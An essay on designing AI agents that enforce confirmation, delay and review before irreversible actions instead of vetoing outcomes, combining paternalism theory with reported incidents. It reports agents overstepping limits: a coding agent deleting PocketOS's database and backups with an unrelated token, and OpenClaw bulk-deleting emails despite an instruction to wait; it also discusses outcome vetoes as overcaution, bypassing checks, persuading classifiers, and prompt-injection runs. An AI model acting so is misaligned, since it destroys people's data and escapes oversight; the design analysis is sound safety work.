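# AI agents that enforce a deliberative process instead of blocking irreversible outcomes

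## Protecting a decision versus preventing an outcome

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing records. People can correct most of an agent's mistakes, but an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects soon enough to matter without unreasonable effort or expense. Developers therefore have to settle in advance what an agent does when someone entitled to decide asks for an irreversible action.

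### Three responses to an irreversible request

The agent can obey at once, apply an *outcome veto*, or require a *procedure* and then act. An outcome veto means refusing or preventing an action because of its result, however the person reached the decision. A procedure is a fixed set of steps that come before the action. *Authorisation* is the state in which every step is validly complete, and the *deciding person* is the human with the standing to make the choice.

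A procedure can include a confirmation step, in which the deciding person sees the proposed action and approves, changes or rejects it. It can also include an enforced minimum delay, during which the person can withdraw the request, and an independent reviewer, a human with no stake in the choice who checks that the procedure was valid. A tamper-evident audit log records the whole process. None of these steps tests whether the choice is wise. Once the action is authorised, the agent carries it out even if it predicts a bad result, because otherwise the procedure would only be a slower way of refusing.

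Suppose a company orders its agent to delete the only copy of an archive of old files. An agent that obeys at once will also obey an intruder using a stolen account, or a manager who meant a different folder. An agent with an outcome veto keeps the archive, perhaps because the files might be useful one day, and the company loses control of its own records. A procedural agent shows the manager who gave the order what the archive holds, checks that she has the authority to delete it, waits, and then deletes it.

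In the other case, a patient decides to stop life-sustaining treatment. Her care assistant is administrative software that handles her appointments, records and messages to clinicians. U.S. law is well settled that adults may refuse health care, including treatment that keeps them alive. If the assistant obeys at once, it may pass on a remark from a bad night as a firm instruction. If it vetoes the decision, it may hold back her message or soften it until nobody acts on it. If it follows a procedure, it promptly brings the decision to the people whose job is to establish that it is informed, free and hers, and does not work against the decision once they have done so.

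### Who starts the action

The agent might delete the archive unasked while doing another job, it might delete it on the company's order, or an employee might delete it by hand, without the agent. The files are lost in all three cases, but the agent's powers should depend on which case it is.

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database to a deletion nobody had asked for. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found a credential mismatch and deleted the database and its backups with a single call to the cloud host. According to the agent's later output, its rules barred destructive commands in the version-control tool git "unless the user explicitly requests them", and nobody had requested a deletion. A model's account of itself after the fact is weak evidence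 of what caused the call, and Business Today also mentions a misread instruction to clean up unused resources. In both versions, no person had decided to delete the database. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the call went through without any verification or confirmation step. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the newest usable backup was three months old. The firm began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the data therefore still existed elsewhere, but it wasn't available when customers needed it, which is why the definition of an irreversible action mentions cost and time.

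When an agent starts an action on its own initiative, there is no human decision to protect. A designer can therefore forbid the agent from starting irreversible actions this way without taking a choice away from anyone.

An order changes this, because refusing it frustrates somebody's choice. *Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986), a study of how far the criminal law may go in protecting people from themselves, separates single-party cases, where a person acts on his own, from two-party cases, where he asks or allows someone else to act. In one example, a borrower badly needs capital and can get it only at 50% interest. A usury law punishes only the lender, but it also stops the borrower from getting the loan he agreed to. An agent that refuses an order puts the person who gave it in the borrower's position. How much that matters depends on what other ways the person has to get the action done.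 A company's administrators can delete an archive without the agent's help, but a patient who communicates mainly through her assistant may have no one else to deliver her message. For ordered actions, then, the agent's power should be limited to requiring the procedure.

When a person acts without the agent, the agent can offer information, such as the fact that no backup exists, but it should not lock an employee's account or enlist a patient's relatives to change her mind. An agent that judged only outcomes would have as much reason to prevent the person's action as its own, because the loss is the same.

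### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry defines paternalism as interference with a person against their will, on the claim that it will leave them better off or protect them from harm. An outcome veto over a choice that affects only the chooser clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether a procedure does, and discussions of that question usually start with an example from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

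Mill holds that if a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". His reason is that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But when harm is possible rather than certain, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reasons are worth the risk. Others should then only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

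People who would all stop the man at first can disagree about what to do next. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, they share no language with him, so they hold him back to find out whether he knows about the bridge's condition. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him.

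Under Feinberg's definition of soft paternalism, the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person himself when that conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to establish whether it is voluntary. His example is a man who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and badly informed. Others may block the transaction overnight. If the man agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, soft paternalism no longer justifies blocking it, and anyone who still wants to stop him needs a hard paternalist argument. This is close to a specification for a procedural agent, in which the temporary intervention is the procedure and a request that fails it lacks authorisation. Feinberg is writing about legislatures, so only the structure of his argument carries over to software, not its legal authority.

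The argument then depends largely on what counts as voluntary. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* summarizes Feinberg's view that a choice can fall short through coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, or lack of careful consideration. Hardly any real choice is free of all these defects, so Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary *enough*. Someone who spreads cherry jam on his toast believing it is strawberry is acting on a mistake, but nobody has the right to stop him. The required degree of voluntariness rises with the gravity and probability of the harm, and rises further if the harm is irrevocable, because an error in judging whether such an act was voluntary can never be put right. This is a reason to reserve heavy procedures for irreversible actions.

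Feinberg argues that a standard that rises with the seriousness of the harm still aims only to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen. This is his answer to the worry that such a standard could be hard paternalism, since the size of the harm now affects whether the person's choice prevails. He also draws a line that an agent's designer can use. The checker may raise the standard because the harm is serious, but not because it thinks the goal is not worth the risk. If the person does not know of a safer route to the same goal, the checker should mention it. For example, the agent may point out that encrypted cold storage would also clear the company's servers, but if the manager still wants the archive deleted, the agent should not press the point further.

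Feinberg allows an exception for preferences so bizarre that they raise a suspicion of general irrationality. This is a weak spot, because a checker who finds a choice foolish can easily persuade himself that it is bizarre. Similarly, illness puts pressure on the patient's choice, so one could call any decision she makes while ill unfree. Feinberg's remedy is to judge some choices against the person's actual circumstances. We would not say, for example, that a headache makes the decision to take an aspirin involuntary.

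The essay *Mill versus Paternalism* treats Feinberg's earlier statement of the soft position as "a very severe hedging" of the absolute ban Mill meant to assert. The boundary between hard and soft paternalism is disputed. A handbook chapter, *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018), criticises Feinberg's way of drawing it and considers several others, but still finds the distinction crucial to most antipaternalist views.

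### What a person can reach and how the choice is made

Soft paternalism specifies when interference has to stop, but it does not quite explain what is wrong with interference that leaves the person no worse off. The economist Amartya Sen offers an explanation in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005). He distinguishes an *opportunity* aspect of freedom, which concerns what a person is actually able to do or be, from a *process* aspect, which concerns how the choice comes about.

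In Sen's example, a woman named Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay in, someone else has chosen for her, and she does not get what she would have chosen. If they instead order her to go out, she does what she wanted to do, but the order still clearly violates her freedom, almost entirely in its process aspect. (Sen grants that her opportunities may also suffer a little, if having options is itself valuable.) A court that sentences someone without a proper trial wrongs them in the same way, whatever a fair trial would have found.

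Suppose a company was going to order an archive deleted next month. An agent that deletes it unasked today leaves the company roughly where it would have been, but still takes the decision away from it. An agent that vetoes the deletion also takes the decision away, and denies the company the result it chose. Yet a measure that counts the company's remaining options would rate the veto well, because the company could still read, sell or delete the archive later.

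Sen argues that no measure of this kind is enough on its own, including his own measure, *capability*, which is the opportunity to achieve valuable combinations of doings and beings. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so someone who cared only about equalising the capability to live long could argue for giving men more medical attention. Sen holds that denying women equal care for the same complaint would violate fairness of process, which capability does not measure, and that this violation can override the gain in equality.

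Designers might have an agent maximise empowerment or option value, both of which fall on the opportunity side of his distinction. Empowerment measures, usually in bits, how much a person's actions can influence future states. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open, which economists ground in the chance that more information may arrive. Both depend on what remains reachable, and neither appears to measure whether the person got to decide.

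### The case for an outright veto

An agent should probably refuse some requests however carefully the person has decided. The least controversial reason is harm to others. The archive may contain customers' records, or documents that a court has ordered the company to keep, and the company cannot consent on behalf of the customers or the court. Mill accepts that society may restrain conduct that damages other people's interests, but he denies that such damage always justifies restraint. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination benefits from the losers' disappointment, and society allows it. Feinberg sets a narrower test. For this purpose, he counts a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also violates their rights. Under that test, the grief of a patient's family would not entitle an assistant to block her decision.

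Lack of decision-making capacity is a different kind of reason to intervene, because a person without capacity has made no valid decision to override. Soft paternalism already covers this case. The agent blocks the request until the person regains capacity or someone with legal standing decides for them.

The harder argument concerns errors too serious to risk. Arneson, who thinks the case against hard paternalism fails, points out that any right protects some interest to a greater or lesser degree. Sometimes paternalistic interference would only slightly frustrate a person's interest in self-determination, while the stakes for that person's good are enormous. He calls insisting on the right even then "fanaticism". Mill makes a related argument. He would not enforce a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require "that he should be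 free not to be free". Read broadly, this would condemn many irreversible choices, since most of them close off later ones. Mill saw that his reasons applied well beyond slavery, but said that the necessities of life limit them everywhere. Feinberg's position, as Arneson reports it, leaves people free to bind or give up much of their own future.

The reply to all three grounds is to define them narrowly and in advance. Even Pope, who defends hard paternalism, permits it only under seven conditions, and argues that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient. An agent's list could be shorter: a court order to preserve the material, the documented right of an identifiable third party, a finding of incapacity by a qualified human. People other than the agent can check each of these without predicting how the action will turn out. A judgment that the possible loss is too great to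 risk does not belong on the list, because someone has to estimate it anew each time. When the stakes are high, the agent can instead raise the standard of the procedure, as in Feinberg's scheme, with a longer delay or another reviewer.

Mill proposed recording sales of dangerous articles rather than prohibiting them. The seller would write down the buyer's name, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, with a third person present in some cases. A procedure can be expensive enough to act as a prohibition, and Mill rejected requiring a professional certificate for every sale because it would make the article "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses.

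Arneson's objection still applies when the grounds are fixed in advance, because a closed list will occasionally let through a disaster that a slight interference would have prevented. But his argument shows at most that somebody may override the right, and does not settle who that should be. An agent that makes exceptions whenever it estimates that the stakes are high enough holds a general veto, and the person deciding cannot know beforehand where it applies. A court or an ethics committee can at least hear her before making an exception, and is accountable for it.

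## Deciding which actions need a procedure and where to enforce it

A procedure takes people's time and delays orders that nobody would regret, so designers have to reserve it for actions that need it. Whether an action needs one depends on how reversible it is, how large the loss could be, who would bear the loss, and whether anyone asked for the action.

### Sorting actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's tool calls into five classes by what recovery would take. The table gives the paper's criteria and suggested defaults. The examples are illustrative.

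| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Listing the files in an archive | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost | Ordering a part that the seller takes back for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
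| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Revoking an employee's access | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Deleting the only copy of an archive | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The default in the last row still lets the agent act once an authorised person approves the action, so it is not an outcome veto.

An agent should not require a procedure just because an action is irreversible. Sending a message with a typo is irreversible, for example, but doesn't need a reviewer. Conversely, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) therefore sorts actions by both reversibility and impact. Its "approval gate" first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then lets low-risk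 actions through and sends everything else to a human. If the list blocks an action that the entitled person has properly ordered, it acts as a veto on outcomes. A procedural agent's list should therefore contain only irreversible actions that the agent starts unasked and actions ruled out by the few narrow grounds for refusal, such as a court order to preserve the files.

Some actions matter mainly because of what they make possible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, starting with reading data, and labels the twelfth, creating sub-agents or granting credentials to another agent, "amplifying". An administrator can revoke a credential in seconds but may not be able to undo what another agent did with it.

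Who bears the loss determines whose approval counts. A manager can approve the deletion of an archive that holds only the company's own files. If the archive also holds customers' records, she cannot approve the loss of those records on the customers' behalf. A patient decides on her own treatment, and neither the hospital's approval nor a relative's can replace her decision.

An agent breaks one request into many actions, so it can be hard to establish whether somebody asked for a particular action. *ZeroGate* (2026) ties each approval to one exact effect. For example, approving the deployment of a program does not also approve sending a notice about it to a new outside recipient. The paper also recommends classifying an operation by what it does rather than by the tool's name, because even a "read" can disclose data or trigger hidden effects in another service.

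### Reversibility depends on the surroundings

How much harm a delete command does depends on whether a backup survives. An administrator can restore the company's archive in an afternoon if there is a second copy in a separate system, but the files are permanently lost if the only backup is on the disk that the agent erases.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible for the action must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log might satisfy only the first condition.

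Their experiments show that a general label such as "reversible" can be wrong even when an undo command exists. They closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts and then reopened them. A plain text box came back intact in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but empty in Safari, and a rich-text editor came back empty in all three. In another test, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. These are small tests on synthetic files, and they don't measure how often recovery fails in practice.

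People also disagree about the labels. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings in the project's own registry of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. He agreed with 75 of the registry's ratings and chose a stricter class for 67. A company that relies on such ratings should test recovery in its own systems and treat any unrated tool as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do by default.

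A designer can often move an action into a milder class by having the system save the earlier state somewhere the action cannot reach and confirm that the copy exists before the action proceeds. If the copy fails, the action returns to its stricter class. Designers should usually do this before adding any gate, because a good copy protects against every mistaken deletion, including those a distracted manager would have approved, and requires nothing from her when she makes the decision.

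A safety copy cannot reverse a death or recall a message that an outsider has read. It can also defeat the purpose of a deletion order, since a company may want the data to stop existing, for instance to protect former customers' privacy. If the system keeps the copy indefinitely, it has overruled the order while appearing to obey it. The copy therefore needs an expiry date that the person making the decision knows about.

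### Testing whether a step is worth its cost

Suppose a company is considering a confirmation step for deletion orders. Let *p* be the probability that an order is mistaken, *c* the share of mistaken orders that the step catches, and *L* the loss when a mistaken order goes through. The step costs *k* each time it runs, and the delay costs each correct order *d*. The company should add the step if

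*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

An order counts as mistaken here if the person would withdraw it if she understood what it would do, regardless of how it turns out. If the designer counted regrettable outcomes as mistakes, the formula would reward steps that talk people out of choices they meant to make.

If 2% of orders are mistaken and the step catches half of them, it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 50,000 = 500 per request when a mistaken order loses 50,000. When a mistaken order loses 5, it saves 0.05. If the step uses 2 worth of the manager's time and delaying a correct order costs 1, the right-hand side comes to about 3. The step is therefore well worth requiring at a loss of 50,000 but not at a loss of 5, and it breaks even at a loss of about 300.

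These figures also show why recovery comes before gates. Without safeguards, mistakes cost the company an average of 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 per request. The confirmation step alone reduces this to 500, while a separate backup that costs 500 to restore would alone reduce it to 0.02 × 500 = 10. Once the backup exists, the confirmation step saves only another 5 per request, barely enough to justify the step's cost.

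A second step is worth less than the first. If it catches half of the mistakes that remain, it saves 250 instead of 500, and if it tends to catch the same mistakes as the first, it may save almost nothing. Averages can also mislead a small firm. If losing one database could close the business, *L* should include the value of the business, not just the cost of rebuilding the records.

Approval rules can interrupt an agent many times in practice. Waghmare and Sufi applied several such rules to recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and counted how often each would have paused the agent. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, a rule that separates reading from writing would have paused the agent 1,895 times, and their own rule 1,904 times. A rule that required approval only for severe actions would have paused it 1,087 times. But in 29 other runs, where planted instructions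 had led the agent to do what an attacker wanted, the severity rule would have paused it before the harmful action only 9 times, compared with 18 for the read/write rule and all 29 for their own rule. The whole advantage of their rule came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaks. No person answered any of these prompts, so the counts measure interruptions and not mistakes caught. People who see too many prompts begin to approve them by reflex, which lowers *c*.

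American constitutional law contains a similar test. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government must hold an evidentiary hearing before it stops someone's Social Security disability payments. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, along with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure. The private interest corresponds roughly to *L*, the risk of error and the value of safeguards to *p* and *c*, and the government's interest to *k*, although the Court did not assign them numbers.

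The Supreme Court held that the government did not need to hold the hearing before ending disability benefits. It mattered here too that the loss could be repaid. A recipient who won at a later hearing was entitled to full retroactive relief, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. Retroactive payment restores the money, but not whatever the recipient lost while waiting for it. Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* notes that Justice Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Marshall.

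Pricing of this kind suits a company's data better than a person's choice about her own life. The company bears the loss, can estimate it, and can revise the estimate later. Nobody else can price a patient's death without judging whether her choice is worth it, and a procedure should leave that judgment to her.

The formula can also justify too many steps when the loss is enormous. Suppose a designer enters the patient's death as a loss of 10 million, keeps the 2%, and assumes that each step catches half of the remaining mistakes. The first step is then worth 100,000, and the seventh is still worth more than 1,500. If each step costs 1,000, seven steps would pass the test, and the patient would remain on treatment she has refused throughout all of them. Extra safeguards help someone who wants to keep benefits that the government is trying to stop, but each further step delays what the patient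 has decided.

For choices like hers, the designer should fix a short list of steps in advance. Feinberg's rising standard still permits a demanding check on whether the decision is really hers, but the check has to end. If two steps catch the same errors, the designer can use the cost test to choose the one that takes less of her time.

### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account of how PocketOS lost its database is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane. He wrote it a little over 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway, the cloud host, could recover the data. He blames both Railway and Cursor, the coding tool the agent ran in. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

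According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test area meant to be separate from the live system. When its credentials did not match, it searched for an API token, a string that lets a program log in to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume on Railway with a single command. It later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment.

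That output also cited two written rules, an instruction never to guess and a rule against unrequested destructive git commands. Crane says these rules match Cursor's documented prompt and his own project's rules. Read literally, the git rule did not cover this case, because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. Anyone who writes rules command by command has to foresee every command that could do the damage.

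The infrastructure had no check that would have made up for this. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the dashboard route checks that the user is an administrator, notifies the other administrators and waits for a cancellation. But in the code published there, the deletion function skips the wait if the caller does not request it or leaves out certain details. A safer default would delay every deletion unless someone with authority had waived the delay.

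PocketOS's volume backups were in the same volume as the data, so the command deleted both. Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the setup screens made the broadest kind the easiest to create. He lists project tokens that can cover a single environment, which contradicts Crane, but apart from permissions for third-party apps, he lists nothing limited to a single kind of operation, such as changing domains.

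Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. That would probably have been long enough to undo the deletion in this case, because Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway also says it will make it clearer what each token can do.

Reports conflict on how much of the data was recovered. Crane's first account describes a restored three-month-old backup with large gaps. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* also reports a partial restoration, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full" and quotes a 27 April post in which Crane says Railway has recovered the data. Abdelwahab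 says the customer has all its data back. The most likely explanation is that the reports of missing data describe the first days. However, the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway, and Crane's post does not say that all the data was recovered.

Even a complete recovery came too late for some of the people affected. According to Crane, customers arrived to collect cars on the Saturday after the deletion, and the rental businesses had no record of them.

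### An instruction to wait

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer, deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had previously behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox.

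Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshots, in which she repeatedly tries to stop the agent while it runs commands to delete emails in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a later exchange in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

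The press coverage is based on Yue's own posts, so the several articles amount to one source. That source is fairly good, since she was there and published screenshots. It is less clear whether the loss was permanent, because one of the commands moves messages to the trash, and many mail services keep trashed messages for a while.

*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software condenses the older parts of a long session. Here the condensed version apparently left out the instruction to wait. If so, the weeks on the test inbox were poor evidence, because a small inbox may never have filled the context enough to trigger compaction.

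### Where the check belongs

At PocketOS, the agent broke a written rule, and in Yue's case, the rule had probably dropped out of the model's input. Both rules existed only as text for a model to read. Such text is worth including because it makes the right behaviour more likely, but it can't stop an action if the model doesn't follow it. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing".

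The alternative is a check in ordinary software between the model and the action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) divides the work into three stages. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, a separate program with no language model in it allows or denies the proposal under set rules, and a trusted component carries out allowed actions. The paper focuses mainly on attackers who plant instructions in documents, but the design handles honest mistakes just as well, since the model's arguments don't affect the program's decision. The guarantee holds only if the rules are correct and every privileged action passes through the check. Even then, the check does not prevent harm from actions that the rules permit.

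In the archive case, the agent would propose deleting a volume, and the checking program would check whether the procedure for that volume was complete. If not, it would start the procedure. The program would not assess whether the deletion was a good idea. The approval should cover only that volume and expire after one use, so that the agent cannot use it for anything else.

The hardest requirement to meet is that every privileged action pass through the check. An agent can bypass a check inside the coding tool if it finds a powerful token on the disk and contacts the cloud host directly. The agent should therefore never hold a credential that permits the irreversible action. The checking program should hold it, or the host should enforce the procedure on every caller, as Railway now does with its delay. Enforcement at the mail service would also have let Yue use her phone to cut off the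 agent.

The agent must also be unable to change the check or complete it alone. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents may edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because such a write could change their own permissions. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying to a text message or an email. But an agent that can read the volume's name can also type it, and one with access to the inbox can answer the email, so the approval has to come from a device or account that the agent does not control.

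A software check stops the model from skipping the procedure, but it does not make the model act once the procedure is complete. The model could still stall or never propose the deletion that the manager has authorised. To avoid this, the trusted component can carry out the authorised action itself, without returning to the model. Railway's delayed deletion already works this way. If nobody cancels within 48 hours, the system deletes the volume without waiting for another request. A patient's assistant could work similarly. Once she approves the wording of a message to her doctors, the messaging system would send exactly that text, so the model could not soften it.

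## Designing the confirmation step

A confirmation step asks the user to approve the particular action an agent plans to take, which may differ from what the user meant even when the order seems clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

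Most agent products have some version of the confirmation step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. It found this step, which it calls "runtime approval", in 15 of the products but only five of the papers. The survey relied on public documentation, so it may have missed features that companies don't describe.

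### What triggers it

Some products pause the agent before every action. Others let it work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network, and ask for confirmation only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way. A product may also ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, when the user's own rules require it, or when the estimated risk is high. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent escalate when its confidence is low.

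Software outside the model should require confirmation whenever an action's effect would be irreversible. A list of command patterns can miss the destructive command, as at PocketOS, and a confidence threshold doesn't catch mistakes the model is confident about. Requiring confirmation only for actions that reach outside a sandbox works only if everything irreplaceable is outside it. If a company connects its archive to the sandbox, the agent can delete the archive without asking for confirmation.

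Users can't always tell whether the trigger is working. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking, and the browser console showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. The chatbot's later explanation was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. An unwanted draft does little harm, but someone who chose that setting would reasonably expect to see every such action first. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. These products change quickly, so the faults may not last.

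The agent should ask for confirmation after it has done all the harmless preparation, but before it takes any step that makes the deletion harder to refuse. Preparation such as listing the archive's contents and looking for other copies gives the manager the facts needed to decide.

### What the person sees

Most products show the raw text of a command, and a few show almost nothing. According to Wang and colleagues, the default prompts in ChatGPT Actions and in the agent Manus ask whether to allow the action without giving any context. A technical user can judge some actions from the raw command, but the command doesn't describe its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review, including 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever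 code the script contains.

A prompt for an irreversible action should name the action and its exact target, describe what will change and for whom, and separate the effects that can be repaired later from those that can't. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), a guideline from Amazon Web Services' design system, has a sample prompt for deleting three database clusters. The prompt lists the clusters by name and warns that the deletion is permanent, that it includes their automated backups, and that other services still point to two of the clusters. The last fact is probably the most useful, because it is the one that the person who ordered the deletion is least likely to know already. Longer details can go in an expandable section.

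The facts in the confirmation prompt should come from the system that holds the archive, because the agent's own description may be wrong or persuasive. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Code, which uses a second model, called a classifier, to judge whether the agent may carry out an action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic left in that prose and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. An agent's claim that "these files are all duplicates" could persuade a busy manager in the same way. The agent can add an explanation, but the prompt should show it separately from the recorded facts.

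The prompt should also mention cold storage once, as a safer way to reach the same goal, but listing every possible regret would be an attempt to change the manager's decision. A patient's assistant should show her the exact message and who will receive it, and leave explaining the medical consequences to her clinicians.

### What the person can answer

The products that Wang and colleagues surveyed most often let users choose between yes, no and some form of "always allow". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets users edit the action before approving it. The coding agent Devin lets users comment on a plan as they approve it.

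For an irreversible action, the person should be able to approve, edit, reject or ask a question. An edit creates a different action, so the software has to look up the new effects and show them before anyone approves. If the manager removes one folder from the list, for example, the prompt should show what will now be deleted. A question pauses the step without counting as a rejection. If the records don't contain the answer, the agent should say so.

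A rejection ends the request, so the agent should acknowledge it and not look for another way to get the same result. Anthropic similarly tells Claude Code to find a safer path when a classifier blocks an action and not to work around the block, and an agent should respect a person's refusal at least as much.

An agent should never treat silence as approval. Cloudscape recommends letting an unanswered request expire and having the agent report that nothing happened. It also advises designers not to pre-select the approve button for risky operations, since someone could confirm one by accidentally pressing Enter. Expiry is a problem, though, when the person wants the action. If a patient falls asleep before approving a message to her doctors, she stays on a treatment she meant to refuse. Her assistant should tell her plainly that it has not sent the message and ask again whether to send it.

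### How long an approval lasts

Cloudscape describes three scopes of permission for routine tools: one use, the current conversation, and all future conversations. Lasting permissions save time, but they accumulate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow programs such as Python, which can run arbitrary code, so a single rule can let through almost any command.

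Taking a permission back can be harder than giving it. Michael and Roesner found that once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app. A new session started without the permission, but a reopened one kept it. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. They still rate the commercial agents ahead of the research proposals on this point. Wang and colleagues, however, found only two products that support any narrowing of an agent's scope.

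A lasting permission makes no sense for an irreversible action, so the manager's approval should work only once and should lapse if the facts she saw stop being true. If she gives her approval on Tuesday and a colleague adds files to the archive on Wednesday, her approval doesn't cover the new files. An expiry date protects against changes that the software fails to detect. It must come after any enforced delay ends, or the approval will run out before the agent can act on it.

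### Approval fatigue

The habit of approving prompts by reflex is known as approval fatigue. The usual illustration comes from Anthropic, which reported in a post on auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company gives no sample, period or method. In August 2026 it put the share at 97%, again without details.

These figures show that prompts seldom stop anything, but not that people have stopped reading them, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. If 2% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of all commands, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. An approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating *c*, the share of mistakes that the step catches. A better clue is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People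 evidently do object to some of what they are shown, although someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach.

To measure *c*, researchers have to know which requests are bad. Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, run through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

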